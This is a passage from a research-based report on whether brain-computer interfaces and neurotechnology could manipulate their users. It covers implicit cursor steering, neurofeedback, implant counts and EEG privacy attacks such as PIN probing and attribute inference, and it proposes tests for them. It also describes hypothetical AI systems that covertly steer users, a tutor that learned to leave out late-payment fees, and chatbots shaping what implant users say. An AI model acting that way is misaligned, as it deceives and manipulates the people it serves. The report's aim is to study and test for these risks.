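It is also unclear how much the brain signal added, since the generator could have used ratings that the volunteers gave each face with a click. *Brain Supervised Image Editing* (2022) made a similar comparison with 30 people. Participants looked for a feature such as "old" or "smiling", and the researchers used their EEG responses to teach a generator to edit that feature in new images. The edits were about as good as those learned from labels that people entered by hand.

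Testers can use a system that relies on ordinary labels, such as clicks, as a benchmark for one that uses brain signals. If a shopping assistant with an EEG headset recommends products no better than one that uses clicks, the headset has not made its recommendations more persuasive. The earlier concern about probing would still apply, because the user may be unable to withhold the brain response.

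Spapé's experiment measured attraction to a portrait, but did not test whether the portrait could sell anything or make a false statement more believable. To find out, testers would have to show the same message with a personalised face and with an equally attractive face that appeals to most people. Without the second face, they could not separate the effect of brain-based personalisation from the effect of any attractive presenter.

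### Steering a cursor without knowing it

*Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people guided a computer without knowing that they had any influence over it. The EEG volunteers, by contrast, knew what they were supposed to look for. Laurens Krol, one of the two lead researchers, later set out the idea of cognitive probes.

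Nineteen people wore caps with 64 electrodes and watched a cursor jump between the points of a grid. One corner was marked as the target. At first the cursor moved at random, and people's brains responded differently to jumps towards the target than to jumps away from it. The difference was visible about 180 milliseconds after each jump and came mainly from the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead.

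The researchers trained a decoder for each person on 600 of these random jumps, which took about half an hour. They used only jumps that went straight towards the target or largely away from it. For 16 of the participants, the decoder then guided the cursor. Whenever it classified the response to a jump as favourable, the cursor became more likely to move in that direction again, and an unfavourable response made that direction less likely. After a number of jumps, the probabilities formed a rough model of where the person wanted the cursor to go.

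The table gives the median number of jumps the cursor took to reach the target. The last column comes from a simulation in which the information about each jump was perfect but the cursor still moved partly by chance.

| Grid | Random cursor | Cursor guided by brain responses | Simulation with perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 | 90 | 23 | 14 |

Using brain responses to guide the cursor closed 82 percent of the gap between random and perfect performance on the small grid and 88 percent on the large one, even though the decoder had not been trained on data from the large grid. On the small grid, the cursor reached the target 88 times and ran out of moves before reaching it seven times.

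Participants did not realise that they were affecting the cursor. The researchers had asked them to judge every jump, pressing one key if it was acceptable and another if it was not. The computer recorded the key presses but did not use them to steer the cursor. The brain responses may have been so informative partly because people were judging each jump carefully, and someone who was only half watching might produce weaker responses.

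The cursor went where the participants wanted it to go, so the experiment was not manipulation. It shows that a closed loop can learn a user's preference and act on it without the user knowing that the loop exists. The designers could have used the same decoder to steer the cursor away from the preferred corner.

Zander and colleagues describe such technology as "systems with an agenda", since the computer chooses what to show to get the information it needs, and they warn designers not to let that agenda work against the user. They also argue that relying on automatic responses threatens informed consent, and that users should always have full information about a system's goals and actions.

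Testers could easily adapt this set-up because the target is known, the jumps are easy to count, and a random cursor provides a baseline. To test for steering, they could secretly give the system a second target that benefits someone other than the user, and record how far the cursor drifts towards it before users object. The original experiment does not show how large that drift could become.

### Designing stimuli from predicted brain responses

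So far, the system has needed a recording of brain activity from the person it is meant to influence. A model that predicts brain responses could remove that need. Developers would train it on other people's recordings, have it score thousands of candidate images or sentences, and show a new person only those with the strongest predicted response.

Data for training predictive models are becoming easier to obtain. In *EEGFaceSem*, Ma, Davis and colleagues (2026) released 67,200 EEG recordings from 30 people looking at artificial faces, together with the numbers used to generate each face. Researchers can use these pairs to study how changes in the image relate to changes in the brain response, which a predictive model has to learn.

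Neuroscientists have taken this approach furthest in monkeys, by synthesising images that strongly activate chosen neurons in the visual cortex. Studies in people rely on coarser measurements, such as fMRI, and researchers have used models to find sentences that raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas.

These are effects on brain activity, and a stronger response in a visual or language area does not by itself show a preference. An unusual sentence may activate language areas because it is hard to process, without being any more convincing. If testers find that a product selects content by predicted brain response, they should measure whether that content changes what people believe or choose, compared with ordinary content on the same subject.

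A company could use brain recordings from a small panel to develop an advertisement, then show it to millions of people on ordinary phones. A test of only the headset used to record the panel would miss the advertisement's effect on those viewers.

### Mood and choice under stimulation

Electrical stimulation can affect mood without any image or message. Lu and Miao list a single case of depression, in which the device monitored fast rhythms in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. When these rhythms passed a threshold set for that patient, the device stimulated the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, deep brain areas linked to motivation and reward.

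The patient's rapid and sustained remission makes it plausible that a device could lift someone's mood at a chosen moment, as the manufacturer in the Cora example would need. One patient's remission is not enough to estimate how often the treatment would work.

Some people who receive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease also become more impulsive in their choices, and may answer too quickly when two options are close. Parkinson's drugs can cause impulsive behaviour too, so a doctor cannot conclude that stimulation is the cause just because a patient has started to gamble or overspend. Comparing behaviour with stimulation on and off, as described earlier, could separate the effects of stimulation from those of the drugs, provided the medication stays constant.

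Increased impulsivity affects how someone makes decisions in general, without directing them towards a particular brand or candidate. Like the shift in confidence produced by neurofeedback, it could still help anyone who controls what the person sees next. For example, a salesperson could benefit from a customer being less likely to pause before agreeing, without having to implant a wish to buy.

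### Kozai's argument that stimulation is too crude

In *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, the neuroengineer Takashi Kozai (2026) considers fears of mind control misplaced. Kozai compares normal brain activity to one office sending a request to another in the same building. The reply makes sense because the right office received the request and knew who sent it. Electrical stimulation is more like putting a charge on the wires that run to every office. The lights flicker and the speakers crackle, so everyone can tell something has happened, but no one knows what it means.

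Kozai's evidence comes from attempts to restore touch and sight. When researchers stimulate the part of the brain that represents the hand, people feel something in the corresponding finger. One electrode may produce buzzing, the next tapping, and another cold. In visual areas, a single electrode produces a small spot of light or darkness, and researchers cannot arrange the spots into a face. He writes that getting one electrode to produce one such sensation can take months. To create a convincing artificial world, engineers would need millions of electrodes, and implanting that many would damage or displace most of the brain.

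If engineers cannot make a person see a simple face, they are nowhere near inserting a detailed belief or a desire for a particular product. This is a strong argument against that kind of mind control. The limits are partly physical, so better software alone will not remove them.

The argument is weaker when the effect does not have to be detailed, because a crude signal can have a meaningful effect if it reaches a brain area that already regulates mood or action. The stimulator changed the depressed patient's mood without sending a precise message, and making someone impulsive would not require a message at all. As the previous section described, stimulating the parietal cortex has given people an intention to move that felt like their own.

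Most routes to manipulation do not involve stimulating the brain with electrodes. A system can show items to provoke revealing responses, wait until a user is tired, choose words for someone who cannot speak, or learn to raise a neural reward. In each case, the influence reaches the person through a screen or loudspeaker, which can deliver a detailed message. Someone can also tamper with a decoder or its feedback without changing the stimulation. Kozai's argument does not address any of these methods.

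Decoded neurofeedback also avoids the limits of electrodes, because it sends no signals into the brain. In the face experiment, participants were rewarded in the scanner until their own brains produced the required pattern. A device such as Synchron's implant only records, so Kozai's argument should not reassure a tester about the suggested replies on the screen.

### What has been shown outside laboratories

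Closed-loop stimulation has changed what patients feel in everyday life. One approved treatment for chronic pain measures the spinal cord's response to each pulse and adjusts the next one. In a trial cited by Lu and Miao, pain fell by at least half in 79 percent of patients after 12 months. The trial shows that a closed loop can keep working for a year outside a laboratory, but it did not test influence that users do not notice, because patients wanted the effect and knew that the device was there to produce it.

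Neurofeedback has had more trouble producing benefits that carry over into daily life. *Amygdala neurofeedback as an adjunct to residential dialectical behavior therapy*, a pilot trial published in October 2026, added fMRI neurofeedback to the treatment of people with borderline personality disorder. The training engaged the amygdala during scanning but brought no consistent additional improvement in day-to-day emotions or self-reported symptoms. The trial was small and could have missed a modest benefit, but its results are a reason not to assume that changes in the scanner will continue outside it.

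The unnoticed effects on preference, confidence and cursor movement described here all come from laboratories. A consumer product based on the face experiment would need a wearable sensor that could detect a suitable brain pattern, and users willing to train for hours. Researchers are working on lighter equipment. In *Improving interference control without conflict exposure*, Zeng, Xing and colleagues (2025) carried out decoded neurofeedback using near-infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen through the scalp. They aimed to help people ignore distracting information, and compared 20 people who received the real training with 25 who received sham training. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who was in which group.

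The cursor experiment's method is closer to everyday use because it needs only EEG, a screen and about half an hour of calibration. A product could combine it with a chatbot that chooses its next message based on the user's last brain response. The persuasion would then come from the chatbot's words, and a tester would have to find out whether using the brain signal made them more persuasive.

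## How many people are exposed and what harm is on record

About 200 people have received an implanted BCI, and several hundred thousand more have used a device that reads neural signals from outside the skull. There appears to be no public record of any of these devices manipulating its user, whether by the maker's design, by accident or through hacking. That is weak reassurance, because most of the devices had little opportunity to manipulate anyone, and users might not have noticed any manipulation that did occur.

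### People with implants

Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* reported in November 2025 that over two decades, roughly 90 people had received implants to control assistive technology. A year later, about 120 people in China alone had lived with an implanted BCI for over a month, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*, which took the figure from an industry forum.

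Synchron's count is the easiest to check. MedTech Dive reported four patients in the company's first human study, and Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reported six in the next, accounting for all ten recipients of the first version of its device. Neuralink's figure comes from the company itself. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* quotes its announcement of "30+ participants", up from at least 13 a year before.

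*China’s Brain-Computer Interface Ambitions Meet the Test of Reality* (2026) reports more than 44 implants of Beinao-1, a Chinese device, based on a count from the Beijing institute that helped develop it. Paradromics, a Texas company working on speech, announced in September 2026 that its first participant was using its implant to talk.

| Device or country | People with implants | Date | Who supplied the figure |
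|---|---|---|---|
| China, all makers | About 120, each for over a month | December 2026 | Industry forum |
| Beinao-1, presumably part of the Chinese total | More than 44 | October 2026 | Developer's claim |
| NEO, commercial implants only (China) | 14 | 5 December 2026 | Yicai Global |
| Neuralink (US, Canada and UK) | More than 30 | November 2026 | Company claim |
| Synchron, first version (US and Australia) | 10 | 2025 | Company claim, consistent with its two trials |
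| Paradromics (US) | At least 1 | September 2026 | Company claim |

Adding the Chinese patients and Neuralink's newer participants to the earlier 90 gives about 230 people. Some of the Chinese patients were probably already among the 90, so 200 is a reasonable estimate. This estimate excludes people whose implants mainly stimulate the brain, such as those with deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease.

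Most recipients have not had their implants for long. Beinao-1's developers report 170,000 hours of safe operation, which is about 19 years in total, or an average of five months per implant if the devices ran continuously. An influence that builds up over several years would barely have had time to appear.

The risk of manipulation also depends on what an implant controls. NEO, made by Neuracle Technology, became the first invasive BCI approved for sale when China's regulator cleared it in March 2026. It detects when the user intends to grasp and closes an air-powered glove around their hand. Controlling a glove gives the system few ways to influence the user's opinions or purchases.

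An implant that helps someone write or speak offers many more opportunities for manipulation. Scientific American describes a Neuralink volunteer who cannot speak but converses at close to normal speed because the chatbot Grok suggests and drafts his replies. Synchron also offers suggested replies. Even if every Neuralink participant and every recipient of the first version of Synchron's implant had such help, that would be only about 40 people.

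### People with headsets and wristbands

Counts of wearable devices are much less reliable. Scientific American reported in 2025 that many thousands of enthusiasts were using headsets, but said accurate numbers were hard to gather. These products mostly use EEG to give the wearer a score for a state such as focus or tiredness.

Yicai Global reported a far larger figure from the forum it covered: at least several hundred thousand people in China use non-invasive BCIs. The report doesn't explain how they were counted. It calls them patients, so many may have used a device for only a few sessions in a clinic. People who wear a headset connected to a commercial app at home every day are more exposed to manipulation, and the figure doesn't show how many of them there are.

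Neural wristbands reach consumers mainly through Meta, which sells its Ray-Ban Display glasses with a band that reads wrist EMG. Henderson (2026), in *Meta Ray-Ban Display finally coming to the UK and Europe*, reported that the glasses would go on sale in the UK and Europe in October 2026. Sales figures for the band are harder to find, but shipments of glasses set a rough upper limit on them. Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*, cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that 96 percent of AI glasses shipped in the first half of 2026 had no display. Models with a display, like Meta's, therefore made up at most 4 percent of shipments.

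Engage's *Meta guida il mercato degli AI glasses* (2026) puts total shipments for the same six months at 4.2 million. Taking 4 percent of that total would give an unreliable estimate of about 170,000 wristbands, because Engage and Counterpoint evidently count in different ways. Engage reports growth of 127 percent over the year, while Counterpoint reports 263 percent.

The number of companies is also a poor guide to the number of users. According to a Chinese research report released in November 2026, there were 1,175 BCI companies worldwide, but non-medical uses were still at an early stage. The number of users could rise quickly if a large company added sensors to a product people already own. In 2023, Apple patented a design for EEG sensors in its wireless earphones, though a patent does not mean a product is coming.

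### What 30 companies allowed themselves to do

In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit in New York, analysed the data policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies. According to Scientific American's summary, nearly all the companies had complete control over the data users provided, and most could use it as they pleased, including by selling it.

The review shows what the companies reserved the right to do, which may be much more than they did. It also covers a small part of the industry, although many of the 1,175 companies make implants, chips or other products that never reach consumers.

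These permissions make some kinds of manipulation easier. Nita Farahany and the neuroethicist Marcello Ienca worry about what companies can infer by combining neural data with other digital records. A company might infer a person's mental health or political allegiance and sell that information to someone who wants to influence that person. A law or policy that protects only the raw recording would not prevent this.

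Yet a company can manipulate people without sharing any data. The EEG tutor that learned to leave out late-payment fees could run entirely on the student's laptop, under a strict privacy policy. Farahany told Scientific American that she now worries more about what happens on the device than about where the data goes. Testers should read the policy to find out which uses of the data are possible, but a strict policy is no evidence that the system doesn't manipulate its users.

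### The claim that 70 percent of devices are vulnerable

The World Economic Forum's *The neurosecurity stack* states that over 70 percent of commercial neurotechnology devices contain exploitable vulnerabilities. The article names no study behind the figure and does not report how many devices were examined, how they were chosen, or what counted as exploitable. Testers should not use the figure as an estimate of risk until someone identifies the original research.

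The figure is less precise if the researchers tested only a few devices. If they found flaws in 7 of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 35 to 93 percent. If they found flaws in 70 of 100, it would be about 60 to 79 percent. Both intervals assume that the researchers picked devices at random, but security researchers may prefer products that look easy to break into.

Vulnerabilities also differ in what they let an intruder do. One flaw might only reveal a headset's battery level to someone nearby, while another might let that person change the feedback the wearer sees, which could help them manipulate the wearer.

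Many consumer devices may still have poor security. The World Economic Forum points out that they often rely on Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, which can expose them to hijacking. In 2018, Ienca and colleagues found that most consumer BCIs did not use secure channels for sharing data. Ienca told Scientific American in 2025 that he believed this had not changed, though this was an informed opinion and not a new measurement.

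### What is on record

As of December 2026, no incident report, regulatory action or court judgment appears to document manipulation through neural signals. The harms on record are of other kinds, but readers can easily mistake them for evidence of manipulation when they appear together in a list of dangers.

Many of the recorded harms are physical or technical. Tu lists surgical complications, problems with wounds and blood vessels, stimulation side effects, and changes in the devices and their materials. The problem with leads that Huxiu reported at Synchron also belongs in this group, since a faulty lead can weaken or interrupt the signal but doesn't favour one choice over another.

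Tu also lists the loss of functions that participants may depend on. Someone who loses the implant they communicate through suffers a serious harm, even if nobody has manipulated them. A manufacturer could use that dependence to coerce someone by threatening to switch off their speech unless they bought a more expensive plan.

In the best-known court case, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv in 2023 to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. The case was about privacy, specifically how Emotiv kept and used the data, not about any influence on Girardi.

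The World Economic Forum also mentions demonstrations that extracted private information or manipulated neural signals. Demonstrations can prove that an attack is possible, but they are not evidence that anyone has suffered one.

The closest examples come from clinical trials, and nobody has shown that they harmed the user. One is the participant who felt that the piano keys were hitting themselves. In unpublished work at Synchron, researchers also found they could detect an error signal just before a user selected the wrong option on the screen. The system could use this signal to correct mistakes automatically. Tom Oxley, the company's chief executive, told Scientific American that this would make the device faster, but that the system would then be acting on the user's behalf.

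The Neuralink volunteer's use of Grok raises a similar concern. Farahany suspects that a chatbot involved in everything a person says will strongly influence what they say, and eventually how they think. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would require a comparison, for example between the same person's replies with and without the chatbot's suggestions.

### What an absence of reports can show

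Matt Angle, chief executive of Paradromics, told Scientific American that AI lets BCI users trade some of their agency for speed. He asked whether people who hand over control will feel that the action is not theirs, or will come to feel that they wanted it all along. In the second case, they would see nothing to complain about and so would not report it.

Suppose a fraction *p* of users have been manipulated, and each case has a chance *d* of coming to light. The chance of seeing no reports among *n* independent users is then (1 − *pd*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/(*nd*), the highest rate of manipulation still reasonably compatible with seeing no reports.

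| Users | Chance that a case comes to light | Highest rate compatible with no reports |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Certain | 1.5% |
| 200 | 1 in 10 | 15% |
| 300,000 | Certain | 0.001% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |

The chances in the table are illustrative because nobody has measured them. They show that having many users does little to reveal problems if cases almost never come to light. In the face experiment, none of the 24 trained participants understood what the feedback measured, so a researcher waiting for them to complain would have learned nothing.

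The calculation is also generous because it treats users as independent. People with the same headset run the same software, so a single update could affect them all at once. For software faults, a tester learns more from the number of separate products than from the number of users.

Clinical trials have not provided evidence about manipulation, because they measure other things. Fierce Biotech reports that all six participants in Synchron's US trial met its main safety goal of no serious device-related harm to the brain or blood vessels. A participant could have met that goal even if their messages had gradually come to reflect the language model's opinions. Results for NEO concern movement, with 81.3 percent of participants showing significant improvement in upper-limb function after 12 months. Even for physical harms, Tu finds that long-term monitoring is incomplete and that studies are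 small and sometimes count the same people twice.

The lack of reported cases is evidence against manipulation that users would notice. If an implant regularly moved the cursor to a "buy" button against the user's wishes, someone would probably have reported it by now, especially in trials where researchers see participants often. It is also weak evidence against deliberate schemes in large companies, because employees can leak documents even when users suspect nothing. It is the weakest evidence against manipulation that a system learned during training without anyone intending it, because neither users nor staff would know there was anything to report.

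### The dispute over whether the risk is near

The lawyer Kristen Mathews told the Guardian in November 2025 that she knew of no company doing this, and nothing on record since appears to contradict her. The difficulty of obtaining training data also gives sceptics a technical reason for doubt. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California who builds brain foundation models, told Scientific American that what BCIs can decode depends on this data.

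Minmin Luo, who directs the Beijing institute behind Beinao-1, says companies must show that BCIs can do things that voice commands and eye tracking cannot. The same applies to a company that wants to use BCIs to influence its customers. It can already learn a great deal from what they click on and how long they look at it, without persuading them to wear electrodes.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies wants rules in place before harm appears. Its September 2026 statement, published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, focuses less on individual devices than on what it calls infrastructures, meaning the devices, models, cloud services and business practices that together collect and use brain data. The group is concerned that effects could accumulate as AI, neurotechnology and methods of combining data advance. It calls for governance proportionate to both present and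 plausible future capabilities, which is a more moderate position than claiming that companies already manipulate people this way.

Mathews and the European group could therefore both be right, since Mathews describes what companies are doing now and the European group describes what they may become able to do. They disagree about whether regulators would see a warning before many people were affected, which depends on the type of device.

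Researchers still have time to start measuring how implants influence their users while the number of users is small. That number is growing by dozens a year, and each recipient needs surgery and medical follow-up, so researchers could add a measure of influence to those visits. This matters most for implants that help people communicate, because their users may have no other easy way to object.

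Consumer devices could expose many people with much less warning than implants, because they do not require surgery. David Lyreskog, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, describes their regulation as a "wild west". A company could sell millions of earphones with EEG sensors and later connect them to a chatbot through a software update. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for earphones than for implants, even though implants record far more detailed signals.

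## Testing what a system can learn about its user

A company that connects EEG earphones to a chatbot can exploit a wearer's worries only if some part of the system carries information about those worries. Testers can measure this before release, using recordings from volunteers. They list the facts that would help someone manipulate a person and try to predict each one from the data the product holds. They then try to predict the same facts from ordinary behaviour alone, such as clicks and pauses. Any improvement from adding the brain data measures how much it reveals beyond behaviour.

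Security researchers call this kind of prediction attribute inference, and it is an established way to attack and test machine learning models. Several teams have applied it to EEG. Comparing the result with behaviour appears to be much rarer, so this half of the test is a proposal.

### How to run the test

Testers should base the list of attributes on the ways the product could manipulate its user. For the tutor that teaches about loans, the list might include tiredness, confusion and anxiety about money. For a shopping assistant, it would include which products the wearer likes and when they are close to buying. Testers should add identity, age, sex and health conditions for every product, however narrow its purpose.

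Next, testers gather everything the product stores or sends, including the raw recording, any features computed from it, and the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model uses internally to represent each stretch of signal. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a shift from "data leakage" to "inference leakage", in which others can infer private facts from a model's embeddings or outputs. A company can therefore expose private facts about its users even if every recording stays on the device.

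For each attribute, testers train several predictors on some of the volunteers and try them on the others. They can score the predictors by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy within each group. If 90 percent of volunteers are not anxious, a predictor that always predicts "not anxious" is right 90 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50 percent, the same as guessing.

The comparison with behaviour needs one predictor that uses behaviour alone and another that uses behaviour and neural data together:

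added value = accuracy(behaviour + neural) − accuracy(behaviour)

A shopping assistant might predict purchases with 65 percent accuracy from a user's EEG, 70 percent from clicks, and 72 percent from both. The EEG alone is 15 points better than guessing, but it adds only two points to the accuracy from clicks. If the test covered 200 people with one decision each, each accuracy would be uncertain by about six points either way, so the real gain could easily be zero.

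A small gain from adding neural data to behavioural data is reassuring only for users who produce plenty of behaviour. Someone who communicates through an implant may have no clicks or keystrokes, and the neural signal then supplies almost all the system's information about them. Testers should choose volunteers who resemble the intended users and record the behaviour that the finished product could access.

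### When a model recognises the person instead

Many wearable devices send a few summary figures instead of the raw EEG, partly on the assumption that this protects privacy. Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy (2026), in *NeuroPriv*, tested that assumption on recordings from 36 people who were either resting or doing mental arithmetic. They reduced each stretch of EEG to 17 numbers, such as the strength of each brain rhythm. From these numbers, the best predictor identified whether a person was resting or doing arithmetic, with a balanced accuracy of 79 percent. Other predictors reached 86 percent for the person's sex, 79 percent for their age group, and 69 percent for which of the 36 people the recording came from.

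The results for sex and age may be weaker evidence than they seem. A predictor can identify a person only if it has already trained on that person's recordings. Once it recognises someone, it can also give their sex and age without having learned how either affects the brain. This leakage across people makes the predictor look much more accurate in testing than it would be on a new customer.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. A predictor that recognised the right person 69 percent of the time and guessed at random otherwise would get the sex right in 69 percent of cases plus half of the remaining 31 percent, or about 85 percent. For three age groups, the same calculation gives 79 percent. Both figures are very close to the reported accuracies. Gomasta and colleagues also ran experiments on a different division of the data, and in those they could no longer infer age.

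| Attribute | Chance | Expected from recognising people, first division | Reported, first division | Reported, second division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 50% | 85% | 86% | 69% |
| Age group | 33% | 79% | 79% | 32% |

The close match does not prove that the predictors worked by recognising people. But if a product's risk assessment can change this much depending on how the data are split, it needs a test in which no person's data appear in both the training set and the test set.

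In *Protecting Multiple Types of Privacy Simultaneously in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used the EEG of 54 people to infer their sex, with 78 to 82 percent balanced accuracy, and whether they had used a BCI before, with 67 to 72 percent. They also trained and tested on the same people, though in different recording sessions. This is a fair test of whether a company could recognise a returning customer, which their best predictor did 49 percent of the time, against a chance level of about 2 percent. It does not show how much the company could infer about a stranger.

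Some inferences survive a stricter test, in which no one's data is used for both training and testing. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) applied this test to embeddings from five models that process brain scans. A simple predictor inferred sex with 68 to 95 percent balanced accuracy, although nobody had trained the models to represent it. These scans show the brain's anatomy, not its activity, so the figures don't carry over to EEG. The models that made it hardest to link two scans of one person were not always the ones that best concealed sex, so testers need to check each attribute separately.

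Developers can remove some of this information. Gomasta and colleagues trained a model to keep what was useful for detecting arithmetic while making sex, age and identity hard to predict. New predictors, trained from scratch on its output, identified the person 21 percent of the time, down from 69 percent but still about seven times the chance level. Accuracy on the arithmetic task barely changed. After any such fix, testers should repeat the whole attack with new predictors, since the old ones may fail only because the format has changed.

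### Testing a brain foundation model's embeddings

The closest existing match to this test for brain foundation models is an audit of three EEG models, BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT. Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, trained predictors to recover the strength of different frequencies in the EEG from each model's embeddings, then tested them on people they had not trained on. As a control, Tai gave the same predictors random numbers, or embeddings shuffled so that they no longer matched the recordings. The leakage score was

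leakage = correlation with the real embeddings − highest correlation with a control

The scores stayed above zero for all three models, which means that the embeddings themselves carry the information. Tai also found that a predictor built for one model worked on another after a simple linear conversion between their embeddings. In all six pairings, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the score was at least 0.081. The effect may be modest, but it means that an outsider could extract information from one company's embeddings using a predictor built on a different model.

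The audit did not reconstruct anyone's EEG or identify people who were missing from the reference data. The strength of a frequency can still be useful to a manipulator, even though it is not a personal fact like age or anxiety. NeuroChat bases its engagement score on this kind of information, so a business partner that received only embeddings might be able to build a similar score without the user's knowledge.

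Tai's main practical lesson is that passing one privacy test is weak evidence of passing the others. Checks for copied recordings found none, and attempts to tell whether someone's data had been used in training had limited success, yet the information about frequencies remained. Adding noise made people harder to identify but left much of that information in place.

### What EEG adds to predictions of purchases

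Marketing researchers have tried for years to use EEG to predict what people will like or buy, but it is hard to find a figure for how much EEG improves on predictions made from a shopper's behaviour. *A systematic review of the prediction of consumer preference using EEG measures* (Byrne, Bonfiglio and colleagues, 2022) looked for the EEG measures that most consistently reflected the preferences people reported. That helps in choosing a measure, but a company that can ask its customers what they like, or track what they click on, needs to know whether EEG would add any information.

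*Improving career guidance accuracy through EEG-based vocational interest assessment* makes the stronger claim that EEG scores have proved more than three times as effective as people's own answers, and appears to cite Byrne and colleagues among its sources. Their review judges EEG by its agreement with people's own answers, so it is poorly suited to showing that EEG is better than those answers. Testers should not rely on the figure unless they can trace it to an experiment that compared both methods against actual purchases.

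Researchers could run the missing comparison with equipment they already use. *Multimodal consumer choice prediction using EEG signals and eye tracking* combines brain recordings with data on where people look. A predictor trained only on the gaze data would be the baseline, and a phone or headset camera might collect similar data without electrodes. In the image-editing experiment described earlier, EEG did about as well as hand-entered labels, which suggests that its gain over explicit feedback could be small.

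### Early experiments on private facts

Researchers have also tested whether EEG can reveal something a person has not chosen to share. In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Martinovic, Davies and colleagues (2012) used a gaming headset that cost a few hundred dollars to measure the P300, a change in voltage roughly 300 milliseconds after a person notices something meaningful to them. They showed 28 students pictures or words related to facts such as their bank or month of birth, and ranked the possible answers by the brain's response to each.

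They measured success as a reduction in entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* log₂ *pₖ*

When all the answers are equally likely, entropy in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers. One unknown digit has ten possible values, so its entropy is 3.32 bits. Cutting that by 40 percent leaves about 2 bits, the same uncertainty as four equally likely options. Cutting it by 15 percent leaves 2.8 bits, or about seven options.

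According to the abstract, the study's best method cut entropy by about 15 to 40 percent. In the detailed results, the reduction was only 10 to 20 percent for most facts, but 32 percent for the area where people lived and 43 percent for month of birth. The result for area depended on active cooperation, because the researchers had asked people to count how often their own area appeared. For the PIN, participants memorised a new code, and the researchers tried to find only its first digit. Their top-ranked answer was right about 20 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

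Small samples also make these reductions look larger. Martinovic and colleagues estimated the probabilities by counting how often the correct answer came first, second, third and so on across the participants. With 28 people and ten positions, even guesswork would produce uneven counts that looked like information. A standard approximation of this false reduction is (*K* − 1)/(2*n* ln 2) bits, where *K* is the number of options and *n* the number of people. Here it is 0.23 bits, or 7 percent. The weaker methods in the study showed reductions of 7 to 18 percent, so some of their results may have been no better than chance.

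Muscle activity can also make a predictor seem to be reading brain responses. The headset had many of its electrodes near the forehead, where they pick up facial expressions, and Martinovic and colleagues note that these produce a stronger signal than the EEG itself. A predictor might therefore detect a raised eyebrow instead of a brain response. This still harms the user's privacy, but a camera could detect the eyebrow too, so it should not count as something that only a neural signal can reveal. Testers can run the predictor on the full signal and again after removing muscle and eye activity. They can also add the muscle activity to the behavioural baseline.

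### Hidden images and familiar PINs

A weakness of the 2012 method is that people would notice a long series of strange pictures. In *Using EEG-Based BCI Devices to Subliminally Probe for Private Information*, Frank, Hwu and colleagues (2013) hid faces in a Charlie Chaplin film for at most 13.3 milliseconds each while 27 people watched. They tried to tell from the EEG whether Barack Obama's face, an unfamiliar face or the unaltered film produced the strongest sign of recognition. Their predictor chose Obama for 18 of the 27 people, while random guessing would have chosen him for nine on average. This reduced entropy by 20.8 percent.

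The images were not hidden very well. Seven people recognised Obama, and only five reported noticing nothing unusual. The predictor did about as well whether or not people had noticed anything, but the groups were too small to rule out a substantial difference. Frank and colleagues also used laboratory equipment with 64 electrodes instead of a consumer headset.

It is also unclear whether the predictor detected recognition, because the brain may have responded to other differences between the images. Obama's portrait was clear, appeared in one corner and made up a quarter of the hidden images, while the unfamiliar face was blurred and moved among the other three corners. A better test would use faces that some volunteers know and others do not.

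Frank and colleagues improved the result to eight correct answers out of nine by acting only when the predictor was confident. They chose the confidence threshold after looking at the same participants, which tends to overstate accuracy. Testers should set any threshold on one group and report its performance on another.

In the later PIN study, *Side-Channel Attacks Against the Human Brain*, Lange, Massart and colleagues asked eight people for the code they used most in daily life, mixed it with five random codes, and deleted it after the experiment. Using a model trained on that person's brain responses, they could usually identify the real code after each code had been shown at most a few dozen times, compared with hundreds of times without such a model. The method never worked for one participant, apparently because one of the random codes was also familiar.

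Picking the right PIN from six candidates is far easier than finding it among all 10,000 four-digit PINs. Lange and colleagues conclude that extracting complete PINs may not be a very serious threat, and they consider privacy a greater concern. A manipulator rarely needs a PIN and may only need to learn which of a few worries or brands provokes a response. With so few options, even weak evidence is useful, and the cognitive probes described earlier would be most effective.

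### Workload and agreement in conversation with an AI

Most decoders of mental states are developed in tightly controlled tasks, but a decoder for a chatbot with an EEG headset would have to work during ordinary conversation. A pilot study from January 2026, *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026), tried to use such decoders in conversation. It had four participants, all men, two for workload and two for agreement. The researchers trained the workload decoder while two of the men did subtraction, then applied it while a voice assistant asked the same two men to spell increasingly difficult words.

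Estimated workload rose clearly over the ten rounds for one man. For the other, it peaked around the seventh round and then fell, and the overall trend was not statistically significant. The words became harder as the session went on, so the rise could partly reflect tiredness or a gradual change in the signal. Presenting easy and hard words in random order would separate the effect of difficulty from these other effects. Hesitations and spelling mistakes would also have shown that the words were getting harder, and the study did not test whether EEG provided any information beyond them.

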